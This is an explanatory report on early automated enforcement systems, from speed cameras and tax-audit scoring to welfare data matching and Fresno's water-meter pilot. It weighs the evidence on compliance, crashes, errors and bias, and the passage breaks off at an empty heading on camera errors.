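# Early automated systems that enforced rules on people, and what their record shows about delegating enforcement

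## What counts as an automated enforcement system, and what were the early ones?

An automated enforcement system uses data about people to find breaches of a rule and then triggers or carries out a consequence, with a machine doing at least one of those steps. The speed camera is the most familiar example. Less visible ones include a tax office's computer that picks returns for audit, a welfare agency's program that compares benefit claims with payroll records, and a police camera that searches a crowd for wanted faces. Governments have run such systems since the 1960s.

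This report covers the automated enforcement of traffic law, tax law, criminal law and the conditions attached to welfare benefits, all of which are public rules backed by public power. A private company may build the system and even help run it, but the state still imposes the fine or claims the debt. The report excludes weapons, software that manages employees and the moderation of online platforms, which raise some of the same questions but fall under very different law.

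### Three stages of enforcement

A useful way to take such systems apart comes from a group of American legal and engineering scholars. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, divide the work into surveillance, analysis and action. (They go on to argue that some inefficiency in the process is worth keeping on purpose, but the division is useful whatever one makes of that.)

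Surveillance covers everything that detects a possible offence, such as a witness, a patrol officer or a radar gun. The evidence then passes to analysis, where people or programs identify the person responsible, decide on guilt and set a sentence, with a trial if the case goes that far. Action means carrying out that sentence, such as a ticket in the post, a GPS bracelet or a prison term.

In a red-light camera system, for example, sensors at the junction trigger the camera when a vehicle drives in on red, though many systems ignore the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of red. The camera photographs the vehicle as it enters the junction and again inside it, and records the date, time and speed. These steps are surveillance. Software then does the analysis, reading the licence plate and looking up the registered owner. In the most automated version, that lookup is the only adjudication. Finally, a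 machine prints a ticket and sends it to the owner's address.

Few American cameras work quite like that. *Safety Impact of Speed and Red Light Cameras* (Peterman 2020), a report for the US Congress, describes police and vendor staff checking each photograph for a violation before a citation goes out. This is human review, in which a person checks a machine's output before or after it takes effect. The Netherlands automated more of the process. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) describes police clerks feeding camera data into a computer network. A central collection agency then turned the files into fines and mailed them without anyone looking at the case. An official looked at a case only if the driver appealed, and few drivers did.

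So the same camera can be part of a lightly automated system or an almost wholly automated one. It is more useful to ask which stages the machine performs, and whether anyone checks the case before the consequence takes effect, than whether a system "is automated". Automating one stage can also encourage automating others. Hartzog and colleagues point out that cheap surveillance produces far more evidence than people can sift, which creates a reason to automate the analysis and then the penalties.

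Their definition is narrower than the one used above, since it covers only crimes and only systems fed by unattended sensors. Many of the most consequential systems worked from files and imposed debts rather than criminal sentences. The three stages fit these systems just as well.

### Four technical kinds

The simplest device for automated enforcement is a sensor with a threshold. It measures something physical, such as a vehicle's speed, and produces a photograph with a time and place if the measurement exceeds a fixed number. Average-speed systems use two cameras a known distance apart to read every plate, then divide the distance by the time between the two readings. A car that covers two miles in 90 seconds has averaged 80 miles per hour. The sensor automates surveillance completely, while analysis and action depend on what the authority connects to it. Identifying the offender can be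 difficult because the device measures a car and the law may want a driver. According to Peterman, some American states fine the owner, as with a parking ticket, while others require evidence of who was driving.

Data matching, which needs no sensor, compares records on the same person held in different databases and treats discrepancies as signs of a breach. Agencies usually pair it with a rule engine, a program that applies if/then conditions written in advance by people and does not learn from data. Bovens and Zouridis explain that a statute with an if/then structure translates easily into a decision tree, but one that lists interests for an official to weigh does not.

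An early American example was a nationwide search for federal employees who were drawing family welfare payments unlawfully. *Project Match* (Jacobson, 1977), a memo from the US Civil Service Commission to personnel directors, announced it in September 1977. Time magazine reported that computers had compared a list of 1.8 million civilian employees with the welfare rolls of 21 states and found 26,334 names on both. Being on both lists was not itself an offence, so investigators still had to look into the matches. In a pilot among some 6,000 employees of one department in Washington, the comparison had produced 216 hits, of whom 77 proved wholly ineligible for welfare and 39 more were receiving too much. Together these two groups made up 54% of the hits, and the other 100 people fell into neither.

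Matching has since become routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* lists programmes throughout the US executive branch, some of which compare millions of records. Matching can also use non-financial data. Zajko's *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (2023) describes a Dutch system that, by the mid-2000s, compared the water used at an address with the number of people who claimed to live there. Matching alone automates only surveillance, but a system that adds a rule engine can also calculate what a person owes and send the demand, so it covers all three stages. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, which raised debts and fraud penalties against benefit claimants, were systems of this kind.

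A risk-scoring model gives a ranking instead of a yes or no. The details of many people or cases go in, and out comes a score for how likely each is to involve a breach, usually from a formula fitted to past cases. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used one for decades. The National Bureau of Standards, a US government research body, described the sequence: staff checked each return for completeness, a computer checked the taxpayer's sums, and a formula then scored the return for the likelihood of error. The formula came from discriminant analysis, a statistical method of the 1930s. In its basic form it computes

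score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a figure about the case and each w is a weight. The analyst takes past cases whose outcome is known and chooses the weights that best separate the bad ones from the good.

GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects Individual Income Tax Returns for Audit* (1976), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that about 70% of the returns audited by district offices were selected in two stages. A computer scored the returns, then people screened the highest-scoring ones by hand. The examiner who audited a return was usually not the person who had selected it. The computer automated part of surveillance, while officials still did the analysis and took action.

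Biometric matching against a watchlist, a list of people the system is told to look for, is the newest of the four. Software turns each face from a camera, and each stored photograph of someone on the list, into a set of numbers. It then measures how close the camera face is to each stored face and raises an alert when the likeness passes a set level. This automates surveillance and the first half of analysis, which is identifying the person. An officer then decides whether to stop them. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), a review of automation in policing, cites fieldwork with police in London and South Wales in which camera position, photograph quality and the officers' own expectations and boredom all affected the results.

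Real systems mix these kinds. The Dutch system for speeding fines combines sensors with a rule engine, and the police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, used several data sources and methods.

### From the 1960s to the 2010s

By 1905 an inventor had patented a device for catching motorists that photographed a car at both ends of a measured stretch of road. The working industry began later with Maurice Gatsonides, a Dutch rally driver who first wanted to time himself on the track. The dates for his cameras come from *Heritage*, a history by their manufacturer, Sensys Gatso Group. Those for the first tax computers come from *The IRS Is Watching You*, a blog post by a statistics training company. Both sets of dates deserve some caution.

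| Date | Development | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | The IRS begins to choose returns for audit by computer, using written rules | Rule engine | *The IRS Is Watching You* |
| 1964 | Gatso introduces its speed camera | Sensor | Sensys Gatso Group |
| 1966 | Gatso presents a red-light camera | Sensor | Sensys Gatso Group |
| 1969 | The IRS turns to statistical scoring | Risk scoring | *The IRS Is Watching You* |
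| 1977 | Project Match compares the federal payroll with welfare rolls | Data matching | Jacobson |
| 1985–1990 | Speed cameras reach Australia (1985), Arizona (1987) and the United Kingdom (1990) | Sensor | Peterman |
| 1990 | The Netherlands moves traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and builds a national system to process them | Sensor and rule engine | Bovens and Zouridis |
| 1997 | Gatso manufactures a digital red-light camera | Sensor | Sensys Gatso Group |
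| Mid-2000s | A Dutch system checks water use against household claims | Data matching | Zajko |
| 2018 | EU law obliges airlines to send passenger records to police, who search them for suspicious people | Data matching and risk scoring | *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* |

MiDAS, Robodebt, the Xinjiang platform and police use of live facial recognition in Britain also began in the 2010s. By then agencies held far more digital data than the officials behind Project Match had, and could link it far more easily.

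Many of these systems, including speed cameras and matching programs of any size, did not use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules or weights from examples. Zajko notes that people now apply the label "AI" to quite simple automation, and that this hides how old the practice is. The IRS formula is borderline because analysts fitted it to past cases much as engineers fit a modern model, but with far less data and computing power. Facial recognition clearly uses machine learning, since it relies on deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks).

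The older systems belong to the early history of AI in enforcement because they established the machine's role in the process. At the IRS, a statistical model replaced the written rules that had done the same job for seven years, and the next step was still an audit. Bovens and Zouridis observed something similar in Dutch student grants, where automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, until officials had little left to decide. An organisation like that can adopt a learned model with very little disruption. However, anyone with access can read the conditions in a rule engine, while the reasons behind a learned model's output may be obscure even to the people who run it.

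### Three terms, and a caution about the evidence

A false positive occurs when a system flags or penalises someone who did not break the rule or is not the person sought. For example, a shop alarm may sound because a cashier forgot to remove the tag from a coat the customer has paid for. Even a small error rate matters when a system checks many people. If face-matching software wrongly raised an alert for one passer-by in 1,000, it would produce about 50 false alerts on a day with 50,000 passers-by, even if nobody on the watchlist came near the camera.

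The burden of proof is the duty to prove a claim. A library that charges a reader for a lost book ought to show that the reader borrowed it and never returned it. If the library sends the bill and tells the reader to prove the book was returned, it has reversed the burden. An enforcement system does the same when it sends someone notice of a debt and leaves them to prove they don't owe it.

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide whether and how to apply a rule in a particular case. A police officer uses it when he lets a speeding driver go with a warning. Discretion allows officials to be kind, but it also leaves room for prejudice. Peterman cites studies suggesting that American police stop and ticket minorities at higher rates, though how to measure this is disputed.

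Inquiries and journalists study failures far more than they study systems that work without incident. The Netherlands is among the best-documented cases of digital welfare, which Zajko attributes largely to the reporting that followed a scandal over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. A country whose system made fewer mistakes, or whose mistakes nobody noticed, would have left fewer records. Favorable reviews, such as the GAO's finding that tax selection procedures generally protected taxpayers from abuse, are less common. Traffic cameras are a partial exception because researchers have evaluated them many times, though often with imperfect methods. For other automated systems, the record overrepresents failures, so it can show how they go wrong and what damage they cause, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

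## What is lost when a rule is turned into a program?

A rule written for people can leave questions for an official to settle when a case comes up, but a program has to contain the answers before the first case arrives. The speed limit seems to be the rule least affected by this, because a driver is either over the limit or not, and speeding is usually a strict liability offence, meaning that the driver's intentions don't matter. In 2013, three academics at West Point, the US military academy, and a law professor at Samford University in Alabama tested how much discretion a programmer has in automating the enforcement of a speed limit.

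### Fifty-two programs for one drive

Shay, Hartzog and colleagues described an experiment in automated speed enforcement in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which is also a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. They took speed readings from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer during an hour-long commute and added a hand-compiled set of speed limits. They then asked 52 programmers to write code that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students without legal training. They worked separately and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's 2013 news report, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*.

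The three groups of programmers received different instructions. One group had to enforce "the letter of the law". Another had to enforce the law's intent, which meant judging how much speeding it is meant to punish. The third group received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and the researchers talked them through it.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, recounts that the programs all used data from the same hour-long drive, yet their results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The strictest approach could produce more than 500 tickets from that hour. Hartzog and colleagues note that at most two police cars watched the route on a given day, and often none did. The specification narrowed the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

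The researchers' explanation is that legislators wrote speeding laws with human enforcers in mind. An officer with a radar gun takes one reading of a passing car, so nobody has to decide whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty. The Prius supplied a continuous stream of readings, so the programmers had to decide how to count offences, whether a longer spell of speeding was more serious, and whether to allow the margin of 5 to 10 miles per hour that Ars Technica says most American officers allow. Each program would then apply its author's guesses to every driver alike.

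A small example shows how much depends on those guesses. Suppose that the limit is 50 km/h and a sensor records a car's speed once a second for 60 seconds. The car does 53 throughout, except for two consecutive readings of 49 in the middle. Four programmers could reasonably treat this minute in four ways, with very different results if each ticket costs €50:

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets | Total fine |
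|---|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 58 | €2,900 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 2 | €100 |
| Each run above 50, ignoring dips shorter than five seconds | 1 | €50 |
| Each run above 55, a tolerance of 5 km/h | 0 | €0 |

With the program that counts readings, the fine depends on the equipment as much as on the driver. If the authority bought a sensor that took ten readings a second, the same minute of driving would bring 580 tickets. Counting unbroken runs of speeding avoids this problem, but then a driver who briefly slows to a legal speed gets two tickets, one more than a driver who never slows down.

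Some of the recorded violations were hard to avoid. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the cruise control was set exactly to it, which Practical Ethics gives as a reason for a buffer zone. The students seem to have seen the difficulty too, since they said no when the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report from the meeting where the researchers presented the work. One student was willing if she could add a secret exception for herself.

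### Would experts do better?

The students knew little law, but specialists may not agree much more closely. *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which experts in law and computing, alone or in teams, each turned a statute into a tool for advising the public. The preliminary results again showed considerable variation.

Even a precisely written rule can change when it is turned into a program. Major League Baseball spent seven years working out how to automate one of the most exactly defined judgments in sport, whether a pitch has passed through the strike zone. The rulebook defines the zone by the width of home plate and points on the batter's body. For *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) followed the project through interviews, documents and visits to games. They found that the league ended up deliberately programming a zone different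 from the rulebook's.

Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone but also makes the umpire's judgment final, so the zone in actual use had always been a blend of the written definition and the umpires' habits. A programmer who coded only the written definition would have introduced a new rule. The league also gave up on letting the machine make every call. Umpires still call the pitches, and the machine decides when a team challenges a call. In a 2024 league survey, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans preferred full automation. Speeding law has a similar gap between text and practice, since officers usually act only at a speed somewhat above the posted limit.

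Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write the code, which involves the same choices. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models convert ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, then used a program to search for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Only about half of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common for a useful comparison were logically equivalent. Pairs with more similar structures did not reliably agree more often, so a reviewer who only looked the trees over could easily miss the disagreements.

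One of the provisions bans certain uses of AI, including some systems that sort people by race from biometric data such as the shape of their faces. Vernie and Grabmair's method generated a hypothetical case in which a company sells such a system to the police. Four models' versions of the law banned the product, and four others permitted it. They differed on an exception for law enforcement, which half applied to any police use and half applied only to data the police had lawfully acquired. The European Commission and civil society groups also disagree about how to read that exception.

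The models were given only the text of each article, without the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult, so the test may exaggerate how much they would disagree in practice. It could also miss mistakes that two models share, since these don't show up as disagreements. Still, a police force that used any one of these programs would be taking a position on a disputed point of law, quite possibly without knowing it was disputed.

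### From the official to the designer

Somebody therefore exercises discretion even in a fully automated system. Bovens and Zouridis trace how that person changes as agencies automate, and they distinguish three kinds of bureaucracy:

- In a **street-level bureaucracy**, officials deal with people directly and decide each case with considerable discretion.
- In a **screen-level bureaucracy**, officials still handle cases, but they do so at a computer that asks for set facts and structures the decision.
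- In a **system-level bureaucracy**, the computer handles ordinary cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design and maintain the system, manage the process or answer questions from the public.

Dutch officials at first assessed student grant applications individually. Later they entered the details from forms into a computer, and eventually the computer awarded most grants without them. Suppose a student has lost touch with her father, whose income counts against her grant. An official assessing her application individually could listen to her and decide whether to make an exception. An official entering her details into a computer could listen too, but might have nowhere to enter what she said. Once the computer awards the grants, her result depends on whether a designer had thought of estranged parents years earlier.

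Similarly, when cameras and a central computer replaced roadside officers, whoever set the threshold for a fine decided how much speeding to overlook, and that decision applied to every car on the road.

Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had made the application of the law nearly perfect in routine cases, where people in the same position now got the same result. But they worried about the treatment of unusual cases and about the power of designers, who make choices with the effect of law although they are unelected and often anonymous.

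People outside government can also hold this power. At the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden gave the example of TurboTax, an American tax preparation program. According to Robohub, he said its makers had built many legal judgments into it, and the tax authority had accepted them more or less without question. Shay and colleagues warned against leaving the coding of law to contractors, because details that look minor can greatly change the outcome. They proposed a body to set standards for automated enforcement and wanted the code to be open to inspection.

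Open code has an advantage over a police officer because people can read it, while the officer's reasons for letting one driver go may never be known to anyone else. But reading the code helps only if people can act on what they find. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, argues that law includes not just rules but also procedures for disputing what a rule should mean in a person's circumstances. A driver who reads the code and finds that it counts each second as an offence needs somewhere to argue that it shouldn't.

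### The case against perfect enforcement

Even if a legislature answered all these questions itself and the program followed its answers exactly, Hartzog and colleagues, who ran the speeding experiment, would still object to a machine that caught every violation. This is mainly because most laws were written when enforcement took a lot of work, so legislators could assume that the police would concentrate on serious cases and let many minor ones pass. A fine that seemed reasonable when drivers rarely received one may be far too heavy if they receive it for every violation.

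They also doubt that designers can foresee enough of the situations in which a rule will be applied. American law often excuses an offence that prevented a greater harm, such as speeding to get someone to hospital, but a speed camera records only the speed. Sensors can also mislead. A robotic car that slid through a stop sign on snow might record that it had stopped, because its wheels were no longer turning.

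Hartzog and colleagues then make a more political argument. Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King broke laws to change them, and they suggest that a society where nobody could do this would lose a way to correct itself. They also expect people to fight back, as activists in Germany did when they made a game of destroying surveillance cameras. People may be less hesitant to defy a machine than a police officer.

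Their remedy is to conserve inefficiency by deliberately keeping or adding human effort at one stage of enforcement when an authority automates another. If cameras do the surveillance, people should review the recordings. If software also decides who is guilty, a person should check the decision, and if the penalty is automatic, a person should hear the appeal. The law can also impose limits, as it does by requiring police to get authorisation for a wiretap that would be technically easy to install.

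Two American cities show how human judgment might be preserved in automated traffic enforcement. In Modesto, California, a police officer spent a few hours each day checking about 40 possible red-light violations sent by the camera company, and rejected around 20% of them. Most of the reasons he gave concerned evidence, such as a blurred photograph or a large vehicle blocking the line, but he also dismissed very close cases. Iowa City went much further, prohibiting the use of automatic devices for traffic tickets unless an officer was present, saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot. That preserves human judgment but gives up nearly all the savings that make cameras attractive.

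The argument is more convincing for some laws than for others. Few people would want murderers to have a reasonable chance of escaping punishment. The point about civil disobedience matters a great deal for laws on protest, but it is hard to see what society learns from drivers doing 53 in a 50 zone. If complete enforcement makes a traffic fine too harsh, the legislature could reduce the fine or raise the limit. That would at least be an open decision, whereas under patchy enforcement the outcome depends on where a patrol car is parked. Hartzog and colleagues prefer inefficient enforcement partly because nobody then has to set the principles for forgiving violations in advance, but that vagueness is a drawback for a driver who wants to know what the law requires.

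Another difficulty with moving inefficiency from one stage to another is that it changes whose time is spent. A slow review before the ticket goes out takes up police time, while a slow appeal afterwards takes up the time of the accused, and someone with a small fine and a job to go to may simply pay. Hartzog and colleagues recognise this imbalance between a fast machine and a person defending themselves in their spare time, but their principle doesn't rule it out. The Dutch fines system let drivers appeal to a person, but few did. Effort spent before the penalty therefore helps an innocent driver more than the same effort spent after it.

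### Who benefits from leniency?

The most serious objection to these arguments is that human discretion also allows favouritism. Hartzog and colleagues accept this, citing the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who has described how police stereotyping humiliates individuals and alienates whole communities. Joh also notes that officers often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. Replacing those stops with cameras would largely remove that opportunity.

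Speeding tickets are an unusually good way to measure favouritism, because American officers often write down a lower speed than they measured, as a favour to the driver. Researchers call this speed discounting, and the speeds on 25,738 Boston tickets show signs of it. An outsider can't see the true speed on any one ticket, but can look for a pattern across thousands. If fines jump at a certain speed and suspiciously many tickets fall just below it, officers are probably rounding down.

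In Florida, the fine for speeding rises sharply at 10 miles per hour over the limit, and the Highway Patrol's tickets cluster at 9. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) used this pattern to study discrimination by officers. Some officers hardly ever gave drivers the discount of a ticket for 9 over, so their tickets showed roughly how fast drivers were really going. Using those tickets as a baseline, the paper found that officers gave minority drivers the discount less often than white drivers. It estimated that about four in ten officers discriminated.

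The bias in this finding lay in the leniency itself. Every driver in the data was speeding and got a ticket, and the result was unfair even if officers treated nobody more harshly than the law allowed. Adding a sympathetic human to an automated system could therefore reproduce the same inequality, even if that person were only allowed to reduce penalties. The data leave out drivers whom officers let off without a ticket, so they don't measure the whole effect of discretion.

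A fixed tolerance in a program would remove this bias by giving every driver the same discount, although people would still choose which roads to watch. It would also allow for hills and small measurement errors. It would not help a driver going 30 over the limit on the way to hospital, who needs someone to hear the explanation and believe it. Everyday leniency should therefore be written into the rule, where everyone can see it and gets it equally, and human judgment kept for circumstances that no threshold can capture. Officials who make those exceptions should record whom they excused and why, since researchers could detect the discrimination in Florida only because the discounts showed on the tickets.

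## How much more do machines catch, and do people then obey?

Few authorities have ever enforced a rule completely, so Hartzog and colleagues and their critics have had little evidence to draw on in their argument. One exception is Fresno, California, which in 2018 compared near-total enforcement of its lawn-watering rules with the usual patchy enforcement across almost 90,000 households. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023; final version in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, July 2025) describes the experiment, which the researchers designed with city officials.

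### Fresno's water meters

Fresno had limited outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week since the mid-1990s. Five part-time inspectors enforced the limit and issued 3,113 fines in 2016. That summer 68% of households broke the rule at least once, and the city penalised about 0.4% of violations. Every single-family home already had a smart meter that sent a reading every fifteen minutes, but the city used the meters only for billing and finding leaks.

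A meter doesn't show whether water went to a sprinkler or a shower, so the city presumed that a household was watering outdoors if it used more than 300 gallons (about 1,100 litres) in a prohibited hour. The 52 programmers made the same sort of choice when they decided what counted as a speeding offence. Fresno, however, tested alternatives by giving some households a threshold of 500 or 700 gallons.

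A lottery divided the households into twelve groups. Nine faced automated enforcement, one for each combination of three thresholds and three levels of fine. The other three kept the inspectors, one for each level of fine. Under the full schedule, a household paid nothing for its first month with a violation, $50 for the second and $100 for the third. Groups on the reduced schedules paid half or a quarter of those amounts. The largest group, with 45% of households, kept the inspectors and the full fines and served as the comparison. The city wrote to every household in advance to explain which enforcement method and fines would apply to it.

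| July to September 2018 | Inspectors, full fines | Automated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Households that received a warning | 2% | 36% |
| Households that received a fine | 0.1% | 14% |
| Households that called to complain or dispute in a given month | 0.12% | 0.92% |

Violations fell by 17% and water use by about 3%. In the group with the strictest threshold and full fines, water use fell by 6.3%. The overall reduction in water use grew from 1.5% in July to 4% in September, and households under automated enforcement were still using less water in October and November, after the summer restrictions had ended.

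These savings are real but small compared with the change in enforcement. The chance of a penalty went from almost nothing to near certainty, yet nearly half the households still broke the rule each month. Browne and colleagues suspect that a permanent programme would have done more. Many people set their sprinkler timers once, at the start of summer, and few would replace a lawn because of a three-month pilot.

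The city sent its first notices on 18 July, and complaints began almost immediately. It had to suspend penalties from 1 to 12 August so that staff could work through the calls. Browne and colleagues put the rise in complaints and disputes at 1,102%, though the monthly rates in their results table, shown above, imply a rise of about 640%. Callers were still a minority, since about 14,500 households under automated enforcement received a warning and the utility logged 1,370 complaint calls from the whole city over the summer. Wealthy households and heavy water users called disproportionately often, even though automation cut water use by roughly the same percentage at every income level. The data exclude calls to city council members, to whom many residents complained directly.

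The city stopped issuing fines the day after the pilot ended and did not resume until May 2020. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more watering hours and raise the threshold to 400 gallons. It also barred fines based on meter readings, which ended automated enforcement.

In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, a comment on the study, Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". His example is a Maryland highway where a driver who kept to the posted limit of 55 miles per hour would risk being hit from behind. On this view, Fresno's residents had tolerated the watering rule because it was hardly ever enforced against them. The council's vote only partly fits this view. A legislature can reasonably relax a rule that proves too strict when fully enforced, and the council did so openly. But it also gave up the meters,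 which left enforcement of the more lenient rule to inspectors who had missed nearly every violation of the old one.

Fresno's customer service line also shows that catching more people creates work elsewhere. Automating that work may not help. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while suggesting a completion date for each case raised it by about 4 points.

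### Certainty matters more than the size of the fine

In Fresno, households that faced a quarter of the usual fine saved about as much water as those that faced the full fine.

The economist Gary Becker's model of crime, from 1968, helps to explain this. In its simplest form, a person weighs the benefit of an offence against

expected penalty = probability of punishment × size of penalty.

When inspectors penalised 0.4% of violations, a $50 fine had an expected cost of 20 cents per violation. With a meter that caught every violation, a $12.50 fine had an expected cost of $12.50, more than sixty times as much, even though the fine was a quarter of the size. These figures ignore the free first warning and Fresno's limit of one penalty a month. The fines may also have been too inconspicuous to matter, since they appeared on the following month's bill and the city charged them in only two of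 the three months.

Better evidence comes from Říčany, a town of 16,000 people just outside Prague. In 2014 it installed cameras on five commuter roads to measure each car's average speed over several hundred metres. The cameras recorded every car, including those within the limit, so Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, could follow 1.3 million cars over 26 million trips and see how fast they went before and after a ticket.

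The local police ticketed only cars going at least 14 km/h over the limit, and did not publish that threshold. A car that went 13.9 km/h over is much like one that went 14.1 over, but only the second car's owner gets a ticket. If cars just above the threshold are driven differently afterwards from cars just below it, the ticket is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It comes close to a randomised experiment for cars near the threshold, but provides little evidence about cars far from it.

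After drivers got a ticket, the share of their trips above the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%, and their chance of getting another ticket fell by 70%. The change was immediate and showed no sign of fading over two years. Drivers also slowed down in the town's other camera zones, and did not seem to make up the time by speeding between them. The cars behind them slowed down too.

The fine jumped from about $40 to $85 at a second threshold, 23 km/h over the limit. Dušek and Traxler compared cars on either side of that threshold and found that the larger fine had no significant extra effect on average, although it did seem to restrain drivers when conditions favoured speeding. In a later paper, they found that how soon a ticket arrived made no robust difference to speeding, although the experts they surveyed had expected it to.

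An authority that automates enforcement can therefore probably cut its fines without losing much compliance. This partly answers the objection that fines designed for rare enforcement become too heavy when every violation brings one. An authority that keeps the old fines and collects the extra money also has less excuse for doing so.

Dušek and Traxler also conclude that tickets in Říčany were more effective because the police kept their enforcement threshold secret, which is awkward for anyone who wants open rules. The police tolerated 13 km/h of speeding, and drivers who received a ticket did not discover this. If they had, their speeds would have bunched just below the threshold, but most of those who slowed down moved to just under the legal limit. If the town had published the tolerance, drivers might have treated the threshold as the new speed limit. However, fairness requires only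 that the tolerance be public and equal for everyone, so it can be small. The town already subtracted 3 km/h from each measured speed to head off appeals. It could announce that deduction and ticket everyone still over the limit after it.

### Do cameras prevent crashes?

The purpose of slowing drivers is to prevent crashes. A 2010 Cochrane review by Wilson and colleagues applied the methods of medical reviews to research on speed cameras. It found 28 studies that counted crashes, and all of them reported fewer crashes near the cameras after installation, with reductions ranging from 8% to 49%. The reviewers rated the quality of the studies as moderate at best.

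A common weakness in this research is that authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. An unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one even without a camera, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the camera's effect.

*Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang) uses better data, from a city of about 13 million people in southern China. Between 2014 and 2016 the city was installing two kinds of camera at its junctions. Conventional cameras took pictures when a sensor under the road detected a vehicle running a red light or going the wrong way. Advanced cameras recorded video continuously and used machine learning to recognise about thirty violations, such as speeding or driving in the wrong lane. Both sent records of violations to a database that automatically texted offenders about their fines.

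The study followed 1,564 junctions for 36 months, comparing those that received cameras with similar ones that would receive them only after 2016. Accidents within 100 metres of junctions with advanced cameras fell by 8.3%, and those that killed or injured someone fell by 6.3%. Conventional cameras had no significant effect on the total number of accidents.

Junctions that later received advanced cameras had more accidents to begin with, so a later fall could again reflect a return to normal after bad years. But accident trends at the two sets of junctions were similar before installation, and a junction's past accidents did not predict whether it would get a camera. The pattern of results also makes coincidence less likely. Conventional cameras reduced accidents caused by running red lights and driving the wrong way, the two violations they could detect. Neither conventional nor advanced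 cameras had a significant effect on accidents caused by offences that no camera could detect, such as drunk driving.

Cheng and colleagues estimate that advanced cameras at all 2,522 of the city's junctions with traffic lights would have prevented 1,190 accidents a year. Their estimate leaves out the downsides of the extra surveillance, which are greater for a camera that films everyone all the time than for one that takes a picture when a sensor triggers it.

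Red-light cameras have a weaker record. A driver who sees one may brake hard to avoid a ticket, and the car behind may not stop in time. One earlier study reviewed by Cheng and colleagues found that rear-end crashes rose by 16.5% after cameras were installed. Another, by Gallagher and Fisher (2020), examined Houston, where voters chose in a referendum to remove the cameras. It found no evidence that the cameras had reduced the total number of accidents or injuries, although they had changed which kinds of accident happened. A red-light camera can therefore enforce its rule fully without making the junction safer.

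### When people shift to another breach

US federal rules limit how many hours truck drivers may drive, and for decades many drivers recorded those hours in paper logs that were easy to falsify. In December 2017 the government began requiring most of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied the effects in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). Large trucking firms had mostly adopted the devices before the deadline, so they served as a comparison for the small firms that had waited. Compliance with the limits on hours improved quickly, especially among small firms, but the number of accidents did not fall. Drivers for small firms also committed more unsafe driving offences, such as speeding, probably because they had the same distance to cover and could no longer hide extra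 hours.

The device measured hours because they are easy to measure, but the purpose of the rule was to prevent crashes. Říčany's drivers, by contrast, did not seem to make up the lost time elsewhere. Slowing down for a few hundred metres delays a commuter by perhaps a few seconds, whereas an honest log could cost a trucker part of a day's pay. People are more likely to look for another way round a rule when obeying it is a greater burden, so an authority should check for that before it counts better compliance as a success.

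### Who gets the tickets?

One of the main arguments for using cameras instead of traffic police is that cameras don't detect a driver's race. It is hard to test whether they treat groups more equally, because nobody knows exactly who is speeding.

*Man vs. machine* (Quintanar, 2017) used camera tickets from Lafayette, Louisiana, to get around this problem. From October 2007 the city parked two camera vans at sites chosen at random from a list and ticketed every driver they caught going more than 5 miles per hour over the limit. These tickets were therefore a fairly good record of who was speeding. Quintanar compared five months of them with the tickets that police officers wrote in daylight over the same period. She inferred the race and sex of the drivers caught by the cameras from their photographs.

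Drivers ticketed by police were consistently more likely to be women than those ticketed by the vans. They were also generally more likely to be African-American, but that result depended more on how she did the analysis. As a check, she compared police tickets written in daylight with those written after dark, when officers can hardly see who is driving, and the results were consistent with the first comparison.

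The vans provide a better baseline for the tickets than the city's population does, because they record people who were speeding, whereas residents differ in how much they drive, where and how fast. African-Americans made up about 31% of Lafayette's residents but only 23% of the ticketed drivers in the sample, a comparison that could misleadingly suggest leniency towards them. The van baseline is still imperfect, since officers concentrated on faster drivers than the vans did and didn't always work in the same places.

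A comparison of tickets also misses stops that end without one, such as when an officer searches a car and lets the driver go with a warning. Data on stops would show whom officers pull over, but they also include stops for broken lights and other reasons unrelated to speed. Neither comparison can show whether the cameras are placed fairly. Lafayette's list of sites came from accident statistics and individual requests, so a neighbourhood whose residents asked for more vans could end up with more tickets.

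### When the camera is wrong

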